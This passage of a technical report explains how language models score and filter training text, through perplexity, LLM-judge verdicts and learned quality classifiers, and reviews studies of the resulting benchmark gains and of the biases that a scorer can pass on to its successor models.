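# Language models that judge their own training text: likelihood scores, self-filtering and inherited bias

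## How does a language model score text, and where does the circle arise?

A language model predicts how a text continues. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it writes by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. It can also score existing text. A program records the probability the model gave to each word in the text, given the words before it, and combines these probabilities into a score for the whole text. Developers use such scores, or judgments based on them, to sort the training text for their next model. A gap in the first model, such as a dialect that was rare in its training text, can therefore carry over to the next.

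### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Strictly speaking, models predict tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model therefore predicts a text that continues with "all" fairly well.

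The likelihood of a text is the product of these probabilities, one for each token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $w_{<i}$ is everything that precedes it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so programs add up logarithms instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood. There is also a problem with length. Each further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so a long essay will nearly always come out less probable than a short advertisement, whatever their merits. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens:

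$$\text{perplexity}(w_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right) = P(w_{1:n})^{-1/n}$$

Low perplexity means that the model found the text predictable.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the likelihood of the text is their product, 1/64. The negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which add up to 6 bits, or 1.5 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. (Natural logarithms give the same answer if the exponential uses the same base.) This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If an unfamiliar surname with a probability of 0.01 replaces the third token, and the other tokens and their probabilities stay the same, the likelihood drops to 1/3,200 and the perplexity more than doubles, to about 7.5.

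Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens and how the model is run. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across models that tokenize text differently. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports two perplexities for OpenAI's GPT-2 on the same standard test set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the articles have to be processed in blocks. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half, which gives tokens near the start of a block some context. A cut-off such as "discard everything above 20" is therefore meaningful only for a particular scorer run in a particular way.

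### Why the score leads back to the scorer's own training data

Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, consists of lowering this same quantity. The training program runs the model over a passage, looks up the probability the model gave each true next token, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of $-\ln P$. Engineers call that average the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential.

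A finished model gives a page a low perplexity in large part because its training data contained similar pages. The text itself also matters. A cookie notice is easy for any competent model to predict, and a list of random phone numbers is hard for every model, however many such lists it has processed. Between these extremes, familiarity has a large effect. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The professor said that he" and note that a model exposed to many such sentences might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. If that model scored web pages, it would give a slightly lower likelihood to a page about a professor who is a woman than to the same page about a man.

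A developer who keeps the low-perplexity pages trains the next model on text that resembles what the earlier model already predicted well. The next model learns to predict such text even better and may then score text for the model after it, which creates the circle. In this report, the scorer is the model whose likelihoods or verdicts decide which text stays, the successor is the model trained on the result, and a round is one pass of scoring, selecting and training. Self-filtering is the case in which the scorer is the model being trained or an earlier model of the same line. Many developers use a scorer from another company, so one firm's model influences another's, but this influence becomes circular only if the successor also goes on to score text.

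### Likelihoods, verdicts and classifiers

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. The mechanism can matter as much as the number. With a hard threshold, a small difference in score can determine whether a document is kept or removed. The filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 instead compared each score with a random draw, in order to keep some low-scoring documents.

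The scores come in three kinds, and the simplest is raw likelihood, usually expressed as perplexity. The CCNet pipeline of 2020 used a small model of five-word sequences, trained on Wikipedia, to compute the perplexity of each paragraph in a web crawl. It treated low values as a sign of closeness to Wikipedia and high values as a sign of poor quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that filters of this sort can perform well on benchmarks, but *propella-1* (2026) points out that fluent nonsense also gets good scores.

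A developer can instead put the document into a prompt and ask the model for a prompted verdict: does this page meet the following requirements, yes or no? A large language model in this role is called an LLM judge. The answer looks like an opinion, but mechanically it is another next-token probability. Jurafsky and Martin show this with sentiment: write out a sentence, add "The sentiment of the sentence is:", and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". For a document $x$ and a question $q$, one can write the verdict as

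$$s(x) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x, q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x, q) + P(\text{no} \mid x, q)}$$

If the judge writes out its reasons first, those are tokens too, and the probability of "yes" depends on them as well.

Raw likelihood is the probability of the document, whereas the verdict is the probability of a word that comes after it, so a page in an unusual style may be improbable token by token and still get a "yes". The probability of "yes" also depends on later stages of training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. The verdict is therefore less closely tied to the pretraining text than perplexity is. It still depends on weights learned from data, and Albalak and colleagues caution that a rating model's biases may carry over into the quality signal.

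Running a large judge model over a whole corpus takes too much compute, so some developers train a smaller quality classifier to predict the judge's ratings. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes LilMoo, a small Hindi model whose developers had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rate a sample of documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, each on a five-level scale. They then trained a far smaller model on those ratings and used it to do the final filtering. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes the same approach for a German model. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rated educational quality from 0 to 5, and a simple regression learned to predict the rating from a numerical summary of each text. Not all quality classifiers learn from a judge, and older ones learned to tell Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages. The scores of a classifier that does learn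 from a judge contain the judge's errors, plus new ones where the classifier predicts the judge's ratings incorrectly.

### Three loops

Any of these scores can feed a new model, and the risk depends on what the scores act upon.

In the first loop, a model selects human text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) shows how this can improve training. A scorer built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B chose 80 billion tokens, and in a small-scale trial these gave better results than the original 100 billion unfiltered tokens, in half the training steps. Because the scorer only removes text, its errors are missing pages, and the remaining pages are still human work if people wrote them in the first place.

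In the second loop, a model selects or writes synthetic text, meaning text from a language model. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, developers trained Qwen3-4B on 500,000 interactions that a language model had annotated, then used it to filter example instructions and answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade programming answers, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only answers that earned both. Performance on benchmarks fell, mainly because this rule had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. The developers then revised answers to the hardest problems until the judge passed them. This restored the balance of difficulty by fitting the data to the judge, so it doesn't establish whether the judge had been right about those answers.

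Meta also found that its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on programming data it had generated itself, and could even get worse. Running the code did help. Programs checked the syntax and ran tests, and the model revised solutions that failed. Any source of judgement that accepts or rejects generated data is called a verifier, and it may be a person, a program or another model. Running a test adds information that the model's own probabilities do not contain, although the model also wrote the tests and could rewrite a test that its code had failed.

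The third loop has no pool of documents. A model answers a question several times, and training rewards each answer based on the model's own confidence or judgment, making high-reward answers more likely. Meta came close to this in parts of Llama 3's development, where the model checked its own step-by-step mathematics solutions and graded its own answers to factual questions. But Meta also filtered the solutions by known correct answers and gave the judge the source passage for each factual question. Without such outside information, only the questions come from outside the model, and a wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one if the model is equally confident in both.

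### Llama 2 as a filter for Llama 3

The transition from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is an example of the loop in which a model selects human text. The method is still in use, and Meta published enough detail to follow it step by step.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, after training it on 2 trillion tokens. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up 89.70% of the corpus. Another 8.38% had no identified language, partly because it included program code, and no other single language reached 0.2%. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 50.73% contained forms of "he" and 28.45% contained forms of "she". Of the documents that mentioned a nationality, 69.4% mentioned "American". Touvron and colleagues described a Western skew. They chose not to filter the data further, partly to avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" that over-scrubbing sometimes causes.

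Within a year, Llama 2 was helping to filter the training data for Llama 3. When Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 in April, it explained that earlier Llamas had turned out to be "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data", so it had used Llama 2 to generate the training data for Llama 3's quality classifiers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July, describes the procedure. Meta assembled a set of cleaned web documents, described its quality requirements, and instructed Llama 2's chat version to determine whether each document met them. It then trained DistilRoberta, a small and fast text model, on these judgments and used it to score every document. Similar classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's labels, picked out pages of code and mathematical reasoning. For other languages, Meta ranked documents with a classifier it described only as "Llama 2-based", even though Llama 2 had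 trained on very little text in any of those languages.

Llama 2 was one of several filters. Rules removed repetitive pages, other programs removed duplicates, and Meta also experimented with a classifier that predicted whether Wikipedia would cite a page. The resulting corpus had about 15 trillion tokens.

Meta wrote that it had tested various filtering configurations, but it gave no results from those tests in its account of the filters. It also did not report how often Llama 2's verdicts agreed with those of human readers, how much text the classifiers discarded, or whose text it was. Llama 3 beat Llama 2 by a wide margin on most benchmarks, but that comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect, because Llama 3 trained on about seven times as much data, with a different mix of sources. Isolating the effect would require training two models on samples of the same pool, one filtered using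 Llama 2's judgements and one not. The case shows that one generation's judgements can shape the next generation's training data, but it is unknown whether any of Llama 2's skew was passed on this way.

### What it would mean for an error to grow

Suppose a pool of web pages is 90% standard English and 10% dialect, and careful human readers find the two equally good. An outside judgment like this is needed because a scorer's errors can't be detected from its own scores. If the scorer passes half of the standard pages but only a quarter of the dialect pages, dialect makes up about 5.3% of the successor's training data, down from 10% of the pool.

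The developers can test whether the error has changed by having the successor score a fresh pool with the same make-up. If it also passes dialect pages at half the rate of standard ones, the error has persisted. If the ratio falls below a half, the error has grown, which is bias amplification in the strict sense. If the ratio moves back towards one, the error has shrunk. Repeated filtering can look like amplification even when the scorer stays the same. If the developers ran the unchanged scorer over the text it had already filtered, the share of dialect would drop again, to about 2.7%, although the scorer had become no worse. They therefore need to measure the loss of text and the growth of the error separately. The next question is when a scorer's error grows, persists or shrinks in its successor.

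## Does choosing pretraining text by likelihood work, and what does the score measure?

Choosing pretraining text by likelihood can work. In several experiments, models trained on half of a corpus, selected by perplexity, did better on benchmarks than models trained for just as long on the whole corpus. However, the best half was not the most predictable one, and it differed between corpora. The models trained on selected text also tended to do worse on tasks involving code, mathematics and other formal symbols. Much of this happens because the score adds together two quantities that a developer would want to treat very differently.

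### Entropy plus mismatch

Suppose that some kind of text has its own probabilities $P$, meaning how often each token really follows a given context, and that a scorer assigns the probabilities $Q$. The average surprise per token, whose exponential is the perplexity, then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x)}_{\text{average surprise}} = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

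The entropy is the surprise that would remain if the scorer's probabilities were exactly right. The mismatch, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by errors in the scorer's probabilities. It is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise.

For example, a scorer that gives heads a probability of one half on every toss assigns 1 bit of surprise per toss, and so a perplexity of 2, to any sequence from any coin. If the coin is fair, the whole bit is entropy, which training can't reduce. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits are entropy. The other 0.53 bits are mismatch, which the scorer could remove by training on more tosses. The two coins have the same perplexity, but only training on the second would improve the scorer.

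Web pages have the same ambiguity. A table of serial numbers has high entropy. A difficult proof may have some entropy and a lot of mismatch. A report of an election held after the scorer's training ended contains a name that the scorer could not have predicted, and a page in a dialect that was rare in its training text is surprising in nearly every sentence. All four can have the same perplexity. Nobody can separate entropy from mismatch for a single real page, because its true probabilities are unknown.

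### The most probable text is not typical text

Even a scorer with no mismatch would give its best scores to atypical text. Suppose the earlier coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, is tossed 100 times and the scorer has the correct probabilities. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.11 per toss. A typical sequence has about 90 heads and 10 tails, and its perplexity is 1.38. All heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Sequences with exactly ten tails come up far more often as a group because there are about 17 trillion of them.

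A filter that keeps the lowest perplexities therefore keeps sequences with too few tails, and a successor trained on them will underestimate how often tails occur. In language, the tails are the less expected word choices that any normal page contains. Text generation has a related problem. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that the common practice of drawing each token from a shortlist based on the model's probabilities systematically leaves out tokens that people choose.

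Repetition can give a page a low perplexity even when the repeated sentence has a high one. Suppose a page repeats one sentence ten times. The scorer might assign 4 bits per token to the first copy and only 0.1 bits per token to each later copy, since it can predict them from the first. One copy alone would have a perplexity of 16, but the whole page has a perplexity of about 1.4. Seo and colleagues cite earlier findings that repetitive or patterned noise often passes for valid text when judged by perplexity.

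Length also affects the score, even though perplexity averages over tokens. The first tokens of a page tend to be harder to predict because they have little context, and they make up more of the average in a short page. Scoring blocks of equal length, as Seo and colleagues did with blocks of 512 tokens, removes this effect. But perplexities still can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign a total of 400 bits to a page of 400 bytes. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 16 and 4. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, divide the total bits by the number of bytes instead, which gives 1 bit per byte for both models.

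### Closeness to Wikipedia

Early filters used low perplexity as a sign of good text. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a separate scorer on Wikipedia text for each of 48 languages and scored Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with them. They then divided each language's text into three equal parts: a low-perplexity head, a middle and a high-perplexity tail.

To test the ranking, Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) on each part and gave them a standard analogy test. In English the head scored 77.9, the middle 74.2 and the tail 62.0. In Polish the order was the same but the spread was smaller, from 65.3 down to 59.9. The ranking therefore reflected quality, at least for this purpose. However, the cut-offs had to differ by language. The Gujarati model was trained on only about one forty-fifth as much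 Wikipedia text as the English one, and the researchers suspected that such differences in training data, more than differences in quality, explained why perplexity distributions varied so much across languages. In the formula's terms, a single cut-off would have penalized languages for the scorer's mismatch.

They also looked at the text in the tail. Some of it was lists of keywords, but some was valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon. So they didn't delete anything based on the score, and left that choice to users of the data.

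### Which band of perplexity to keep

Other corpus builders did delete high-perplexity text, because it was unnatural by Wikipedia's standard. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested whether this was the right text to remove. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already been through rule-based cleaning, split them into sequences of equal length, and scored each sequence with models of between 124 million and 52 billion parameters. Then they kept the bottom, middle or top 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data by score, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model from scratch on each selection.

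Models trained on text from the middle of the perplexity ranking did best. Training on the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results, and using a larger model to score the text made them worse still. With the 52-billion-parameter scorer, training on the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, but the models trained on less text had to repeat it more often. Every 124-million-parameter model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, which meant about four passes over the full data and more than fourteen over the 30% selection. Two other scores took more compute, one based on the size of a model's prediction errors and one on how much text it could reproduce word for word, but selecting by them worked about as well as deleting sequences at random.

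Filtering with a 52-billion-parameter scorer gave 2.2% lower perplexity than the best result with a 124-million-parameter scorer. A small scorer trained on Wikipedia did slightly better than one trained on Common Crawl. For trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, even random deletion beat training on the full data, so part of the apparent benefit of filtering at that size did not depend on which text the filter removed. Perplexity selection still did better than random deletion.

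In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small scorer could choose data for much larger models. They trained a 125-million-parameter scorer on one random part of a corpus and used it to score the rest. They then trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the selected text and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks. They adjusted the test scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

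The researchers did this for two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 kinds of source, and only about 16% of it is general web text, while about 81% of Dolma is web text from Common Crawl. Of the options they tried, keeping half the data worked best for both corpora, but the best half was the one with the highest perplexity for the Pile and the middle half by perplexity for Dolma.

| Corpus and model size | Half kept | Average score, unfiltered → filtered | Symbolic problem solving, unfiltered → filtered | Reduction in steps to match the unfiltered model |
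|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | High | 13.73 → 15.62 | 3.53 → 3.36 | 1.31× |
| Pile, 3 billion | High | 18.63 → 20.67 | 4.88 → 2.91 | 1.45× |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 → 15.35 | 3.58 → 3.44 | 1.29× |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 → 19.79 | 4.40 → 3.30 | 1.14× |

The average improved in all four cases, which is good evidence that a small scorer's perplexities contain useful information. Symbolic problem solving got worse in all four, though only slightly at 1 billion parameters. This may be because the filter changed the mix of sources. In the Pile, the share of general web text nearly doubled, while the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and full-text biomedical papers fell to a third or less of what they had been. Code and papers have many fixed forms, so they were probably common in the low-perplexity half that the filter removed.

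This also leaves some doubt about what produced the gains. Most of the tasks tested general knowledge, common sense and language, and a model may do better on those simply because it trained on more web pages. Comparing the filtered corpus to a random sample with the same mix of sources would show how much selecting individual pages contributed.

The advantage also depended on the amount of data and training. When Ankner and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter models five times as long, the gain fell slightly on the Pile, from 1.89 to 1.74 points, and more sharply on Dolma, from 1.51 to 0.84. When data was scarce, filtering helped only if training required at most two passes over the original corpus, equivalent to four over the filtered half.

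One of their results weakens the earlier evidence from Marion and colleagues. The filtered 1-billion-parameter models did better on the tasks but were worse at predicting held-out text from the original corpus, with perplexity rising from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma. A model trained on a selection should be worse at predicting what the selection left out, so held-out perplexity, the main measure in *When Less is More*, can get worse while ability improves. Marion and colleagues also tested some of their models on six language-understanding tasks. The models trained on the middle band usually scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one, but random deletion also improved scores on some tasks.

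Low perplexity is a good sign in CCNet and a bad one here because, as Ankner and colleagues point out, the scores measure different things. When the scoring model is trained on a curated corpus such as Wikipedia, its score measures how closely a page resembles that corpus. When the model is trained on a random sample of the text it scores, the score measures something closer to difficulty, and a model has little left to learn from the easiest text.

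### Subtracting one model's loss from another's

If high perplexity can come from either noise or useful difficulty, a second model can help to tell them apart. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed a method called reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. A developer first trains a small reference model on data held out from the main run. A program then records the reference model's loss on every remaining training example. During the main run, the program repeatedly draws a large batch, computes the current model's loss on each example, subtracts the recorded loss, and trains only on the examples with the largest difference:

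$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{current}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Averaged over text with the probabilities $P$, each loss is entropy plus mismatch, and the entropy is the same for both models. It cancels:

$$\big[H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{current}})\big] - \big[H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{reference}})\big] = D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{current}}) - D(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{reference}})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy and $D$ the mismatch. The entropy cancels, leaving the current model's mismatch minus the reference model's. A fair coin now scores zero. The coin that lands heads 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits if the reference model has the right probabilities for it, but zero if the reference model also gives heads a probability of one half.

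The following table shows the same reasoning for text, with invented losses in bits per token. The last three rows have the same loss under the current model (a perplexity of about 10), so a perplexity filter would treat them alike.

| Text | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Random digits | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Chemistry that only the reference model has trained on | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
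| Dialect that was rare in both models' training text | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the reference model's loss stops random digits from looking like hard but useful material, and it gives a low score to text that both models already predict well. It also helps when only the current model has a gap in what it has learned, because the reference model's lower loss on the chemistry shows that the material can be learned. It doesn't correct for a gap that both models share. The dialect looks like noise because the reference model is nearly as bad at predicting it. A new fact, such as the name of last week's election winner, also looks like noise if neither model has been trained on it.

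Mindermann and colleagues see part of this as an advantage. An unusual example has few neighbours in the held-out data, so learning it will do little to lower the average loss there, and their method is meant to skip it. That is correct if the goal is to do well on average over text like the training corpus, but it also means the method will favour common text over rare text. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which applies the method to language models, also notes that noise and outliers both score low because both models have a high loss on them.

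The original evidence for RHO-LOSS came mainly from images. On a web-scraped set of over a million clothing photographs, many of them mislabeled, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training in one-eighteenth of the steps, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. In controlled tests, selecting examples by highest loss, without subtracting the reference model's loss, mostly chose ones that the experimenters had deliberately mislabeled. The only text experiments used two small sentence-classification tasks, which are weak evidence about pretraining. Fewer steps also don't necessarily mean less computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of methods for speeding up language-model training, lists three sources of extra computation: training the reference model, running it over all the data, and scoring the large batches during the main run. A developer can spread the first two over many training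 runs but has to repeat the third in each one.

*Rho-1* (2024) moved the subtraction from whole examples to single tokens. Its developers trained a reference model on high-quality text, computed the difference in loss for each token $x_i$, and trained only on the tokens in the top $k$ percent:

$$L_\Delta(x_i) = L_\theta(x_i) - L_{\text{RM}}(x_i)$$

$L_\theta$ is the loss of the model in training and $L_{\text{RM}}$ is the loss of the reference model. Because the method selects individual tokens, it can train on a clear explanation in a chemistry page and skip a random catalogue number next to it. *ssToken* (2025) describes *Rho-1* as trying to pick tokens whose loss starts high and falls during training. *Rho-1* tries to avoid tokens whose loss stays low because the model has already learned them, and tokens whose loss stays high or rises because they are noisy or too hard.

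The score also depends on what text the reference model was trained on. In RHO-LOSS, the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, so a dialect that makes up 10% of one makes up about 10% of the other, and the reference model has some chance of learning it. In *Rho-1*, people choose the reference text. If they leave a dialect out, the reference model will probably predict it no better than the current model does, and tokens typical of the dialect will score near zero or below. Subtraction removes the effect of entropy from the score, but the people who choose the reference corpus now decide what counts as good text.

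### Comparing the losses of many models

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto choose pretraining text using the losses of 90 publicly available language models rather than just one. The models differ in size, design and training data. For each web domain, such as a newspaper's site or a question-and-answer forum, the researchers check whether the models that predict its text better also do better on a chosen benchmark. If so, the domain is a promising source of training text for that benchmark.

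The calculation goes through every pair of models $k$ and $l$. Let $y$ be a model's error on the benchmark and $x_j$ its loss on domain $j$. The score of the domain is then

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \text{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\big(\text{rank}_j(x_{k,j}) - \text{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\big)$$

If the model with the larger benchmark error also has the larger loss on the domain, the pair raises the domain's score, and raises it more when their losses are further apart in the ranking. If the order is reversed, the pair lowers the score. A program then takes all the text from the highest-scoring domain, then the next, until it has enough. Thrush and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognize pages like the selected ones, so they could select single pages as well as whole domains.

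Entropy cancels out here too, because a site full of random numbers raises the loss of all 90 models by about the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. With 90 models, the oddities of any single one also have little effect. But if nearly all the models have seen hardly any text in some dialect, their losses on it will differ mostly by chance, and sites in that dialect will tend to score near zero. The method can also only find text on which lower loss correlates with better performance on the chosen benchmark.

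Thrush and colleagues support the method with a proof that assumes benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the domain losses and that these losses vary independently. Real losses probably do not vary independently, since a strong model tends to predict almost everything better than a weak one, so the experiments are more convincing than the proof. With models of 160 million parameters, the method beat DSIR, a popular technique that selects text whose word statistics match a reference corpus, on all eight benchmarks. It also matched the best classifier from DataComp-LM, a large comparison of data-selection methods, whose developers had hand-picked the classifier's examples of good text. The researchers then preregistered larger tests, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks. In these tests, the method beat that classifier on lightly processed web text, and the two were close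 on text that had already been heavily filtered.

This is one of the better results for likelihood as a signal. The method scores pages by a pattern across models, which it then checks against something outside those models, and doesn't score a page higher just for being probable.

### How much of the signal is word frequency?

A 2025 experiment by Seo and colleagues raises the question of how much a perplexity filter gains from using a language model at all. They start from the fact that the probability of a token in context already contains its overall frequency. By Bayes' rule,

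$$-\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = -\log P(w_i) - \log\frac{P(w_{<i} \mid w_i)}{P(w_{<i})}$$

The first term on the right depends only on how common the token is. The second measures how well the token fits its context and is the only one that requires a language model. Seo and colleagues dropped the second term. They counted how often each token occurs in the corpus, computed the average log-frequency of the tokens in each block of text and the standard deviation of their frequencies, and discarded the blocks farthest from the median on either measure. The idea is that normal prose, unlike a list of nouns or a page of line breaks, has a fairly stable mix of very common words such as "the" and rarer words that carry the content.

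They compared the frequency filter with others by selecting about 3 billion tokens from a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma and training models with 1.5 billion parameters. On average over 20 benchmarks, where 0 again means random guessing, the frequency filter scored 9.20, the perplexity filter 8.22, DSIR 7.56 and no filter 5.78. For models with 137 million parameters, the frequency filter again came first at 6.65, followed by DSIR at 5.60 and perplexity at 5.26. The frequency filter took about 15 minutes on CPUs, while training and running the perplexity scorer took 216 GPU-hours.

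The frequency filter ignores word order, so shuffling the words on a page would not change its score. Its lead over the perplexity filter suggests that much of the benefit of perplexity filtering, on this kind of corpus, comes from removing pages with a strange mix of words. Context may still help, however. When each filter discarded the most extreme 10% of pages, only about half of the pages that perplexity rejected were also outliers in average frequency. The perplexity filter was slightly ahead on world knowledge and common sense, while the frequency filter's lead came from language understanding and symbolic tasks. The scorer also had only 137 million parameters, and Marion and colleagues had found that larger scorers select better. The experiment therefore shows that using a small model to take account of context may not justify the extra compute, but it leaves open how much a large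 model could add.

Filtering did the clearest harm on the symbolic tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.22 without a filter, 11.13 with the frequency filter and 7.91 with the perplexity filter. The smaller model showed almost the same drop. This agrees with the results of Ankner and colleagues, though the loss here was much larger in absolute terms.

When Seo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a corpus that consisted mostly of program code, perplexity filtering raised the larger model's symbolic score from 9.51 to 11.21, though the smaller model's fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. Perplexity filters therefore do not always handle code badly. Their filter discards the text farthest from the corpus's median perplexity, which ordinary web pages determine in Dolma and code determines in the second corpus. Much of the damage in Dolma probably came from code and mathematics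 being in the minority.

The frequency filter has a similar weakness. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the filter classed nearly all of it as outliers. Once the amount passed 20%, the filter rejected Chinese text no more often than chance would predict. They consider this useful, arguing that a model cannot learn a language from a tiny sample, so the text is effectively noise. They may be right for a model trained on that corpus alone. But the filter does not measure the quality of the Chinese pages, which was the same in both cases.

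### Small budgets and obscure facts

Developers also use perplexity to select data for fine-tuning, in which they train a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, fine-tuned two code-completion models and discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They reasoned that the model had already mastered the low-perplexity examples and that the high-perplexity ones contained more errors. Each model's own base version scored the examples, so this was self-filtering, and the two models ended up with different training sets.

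Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, argue that the best band depends on how much data a developer can keep. They advise keeping easy examples when that amount is large and moving towards the middle as it shrinks. For very small amounts, they draw at random from a wide middle band to avoid a selection of near-identical examples. For mathematics problems, they score the worked solution and the final answer separately, give the answer half the weight, and leave the question out of the score.

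The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for three sizes of Llama model. All columns except the first use 10% of the training examples.

| Model size | All data | Random 10% | Middle perplexity | High perplexity | PPL-Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 39.88 | 35.94 | 34.95 | 31.92 | 36.32 |
| 3 billion | 61.87 | 62.55 | 59.89 | 59.89 | 62.77 |
| 8 billion | 71.42 | 64.67 | 65.13 | 58.76 | 67.25 |

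On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with the selected tenth of the data than with all of it, but it beat a random tenth by only 0.22 points. The evidence for the method is stronger on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the same model scored 32.0 with the selected tenth, 28.8 with a random tenth and 27.2 with all the data. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed below its full-data score on both tests, even in another comparison in the same paper that gives it 70.24 on GSM8K with 10% of the data. The fixed bands that Ankner and colleagues had recommended for pretraining did worse than random selection in most of the GSM8K comparisons with a tenth of the data, so bands that work for billions of tokens of web text do not seem to work for a few hundred mathematics problems.

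These experiments provide little information about what was in the discarded text, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined it in *POINTS*. To build a model that handles both images and text, they ranked the captions of 5 million images by perplexity and trained on the 20% with the lowest. The resulting model averaged 59.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.0 for the full 5 million and 58.8 for a larger set of 20 million. They did not report a result for a random 20%, so the smaller size alone may explain some of the gain, since going from 20 million to 5 million had also helped a little.

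When they compared the captions at the two ends of the ranking, they found that those with the highest perplexity often contained obscure facts, such as the version numbers of games and the serial numbers of computers, but were not of lower quality. This may be because a language model had already rewritten all the captions into fluent sentences, so differences in perplexity came mostly from how predictable the content was and little from bad grammar or garbled text.

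Liu and colleagues concluded that rare facts of this kind help a model little at that stage of training and can even hinder it. That may be right for serial numbers, but the score would be just as high for a rare disease or the name of a village. The benchmarks they used test general abilities, such as reading charts and solving mathematics problems, so a model could lose many rare facts without a noticeable drop in its average result.

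## What changes when a model is asked for a verdict and a classifier learns it?

A developer can ask an LLM judge whether a page meets a written standard, or rubric, instead of relying on the page's perplexity. In several experiments from 2024, filters based on such verdicts raised benchmark scores, often by more than perplexity filters did. Developers can also change the rubric without retraining the judge. However, how the judge interprets the rubric depends on its own training, and the small classifier that is usually trained on its verdicts to replace it can learn shortcuts that aren't in the rubric.

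### From a rubric to a filter for the whole web

As with Llama 3, developers usually have the large model rate only a sample of pages and use a quality classifier for the rest of the corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues published the full rubric, threshold and test results for such a filter in *The FineWeb Datasets* when they released FineWeb-Edu in June 2024.

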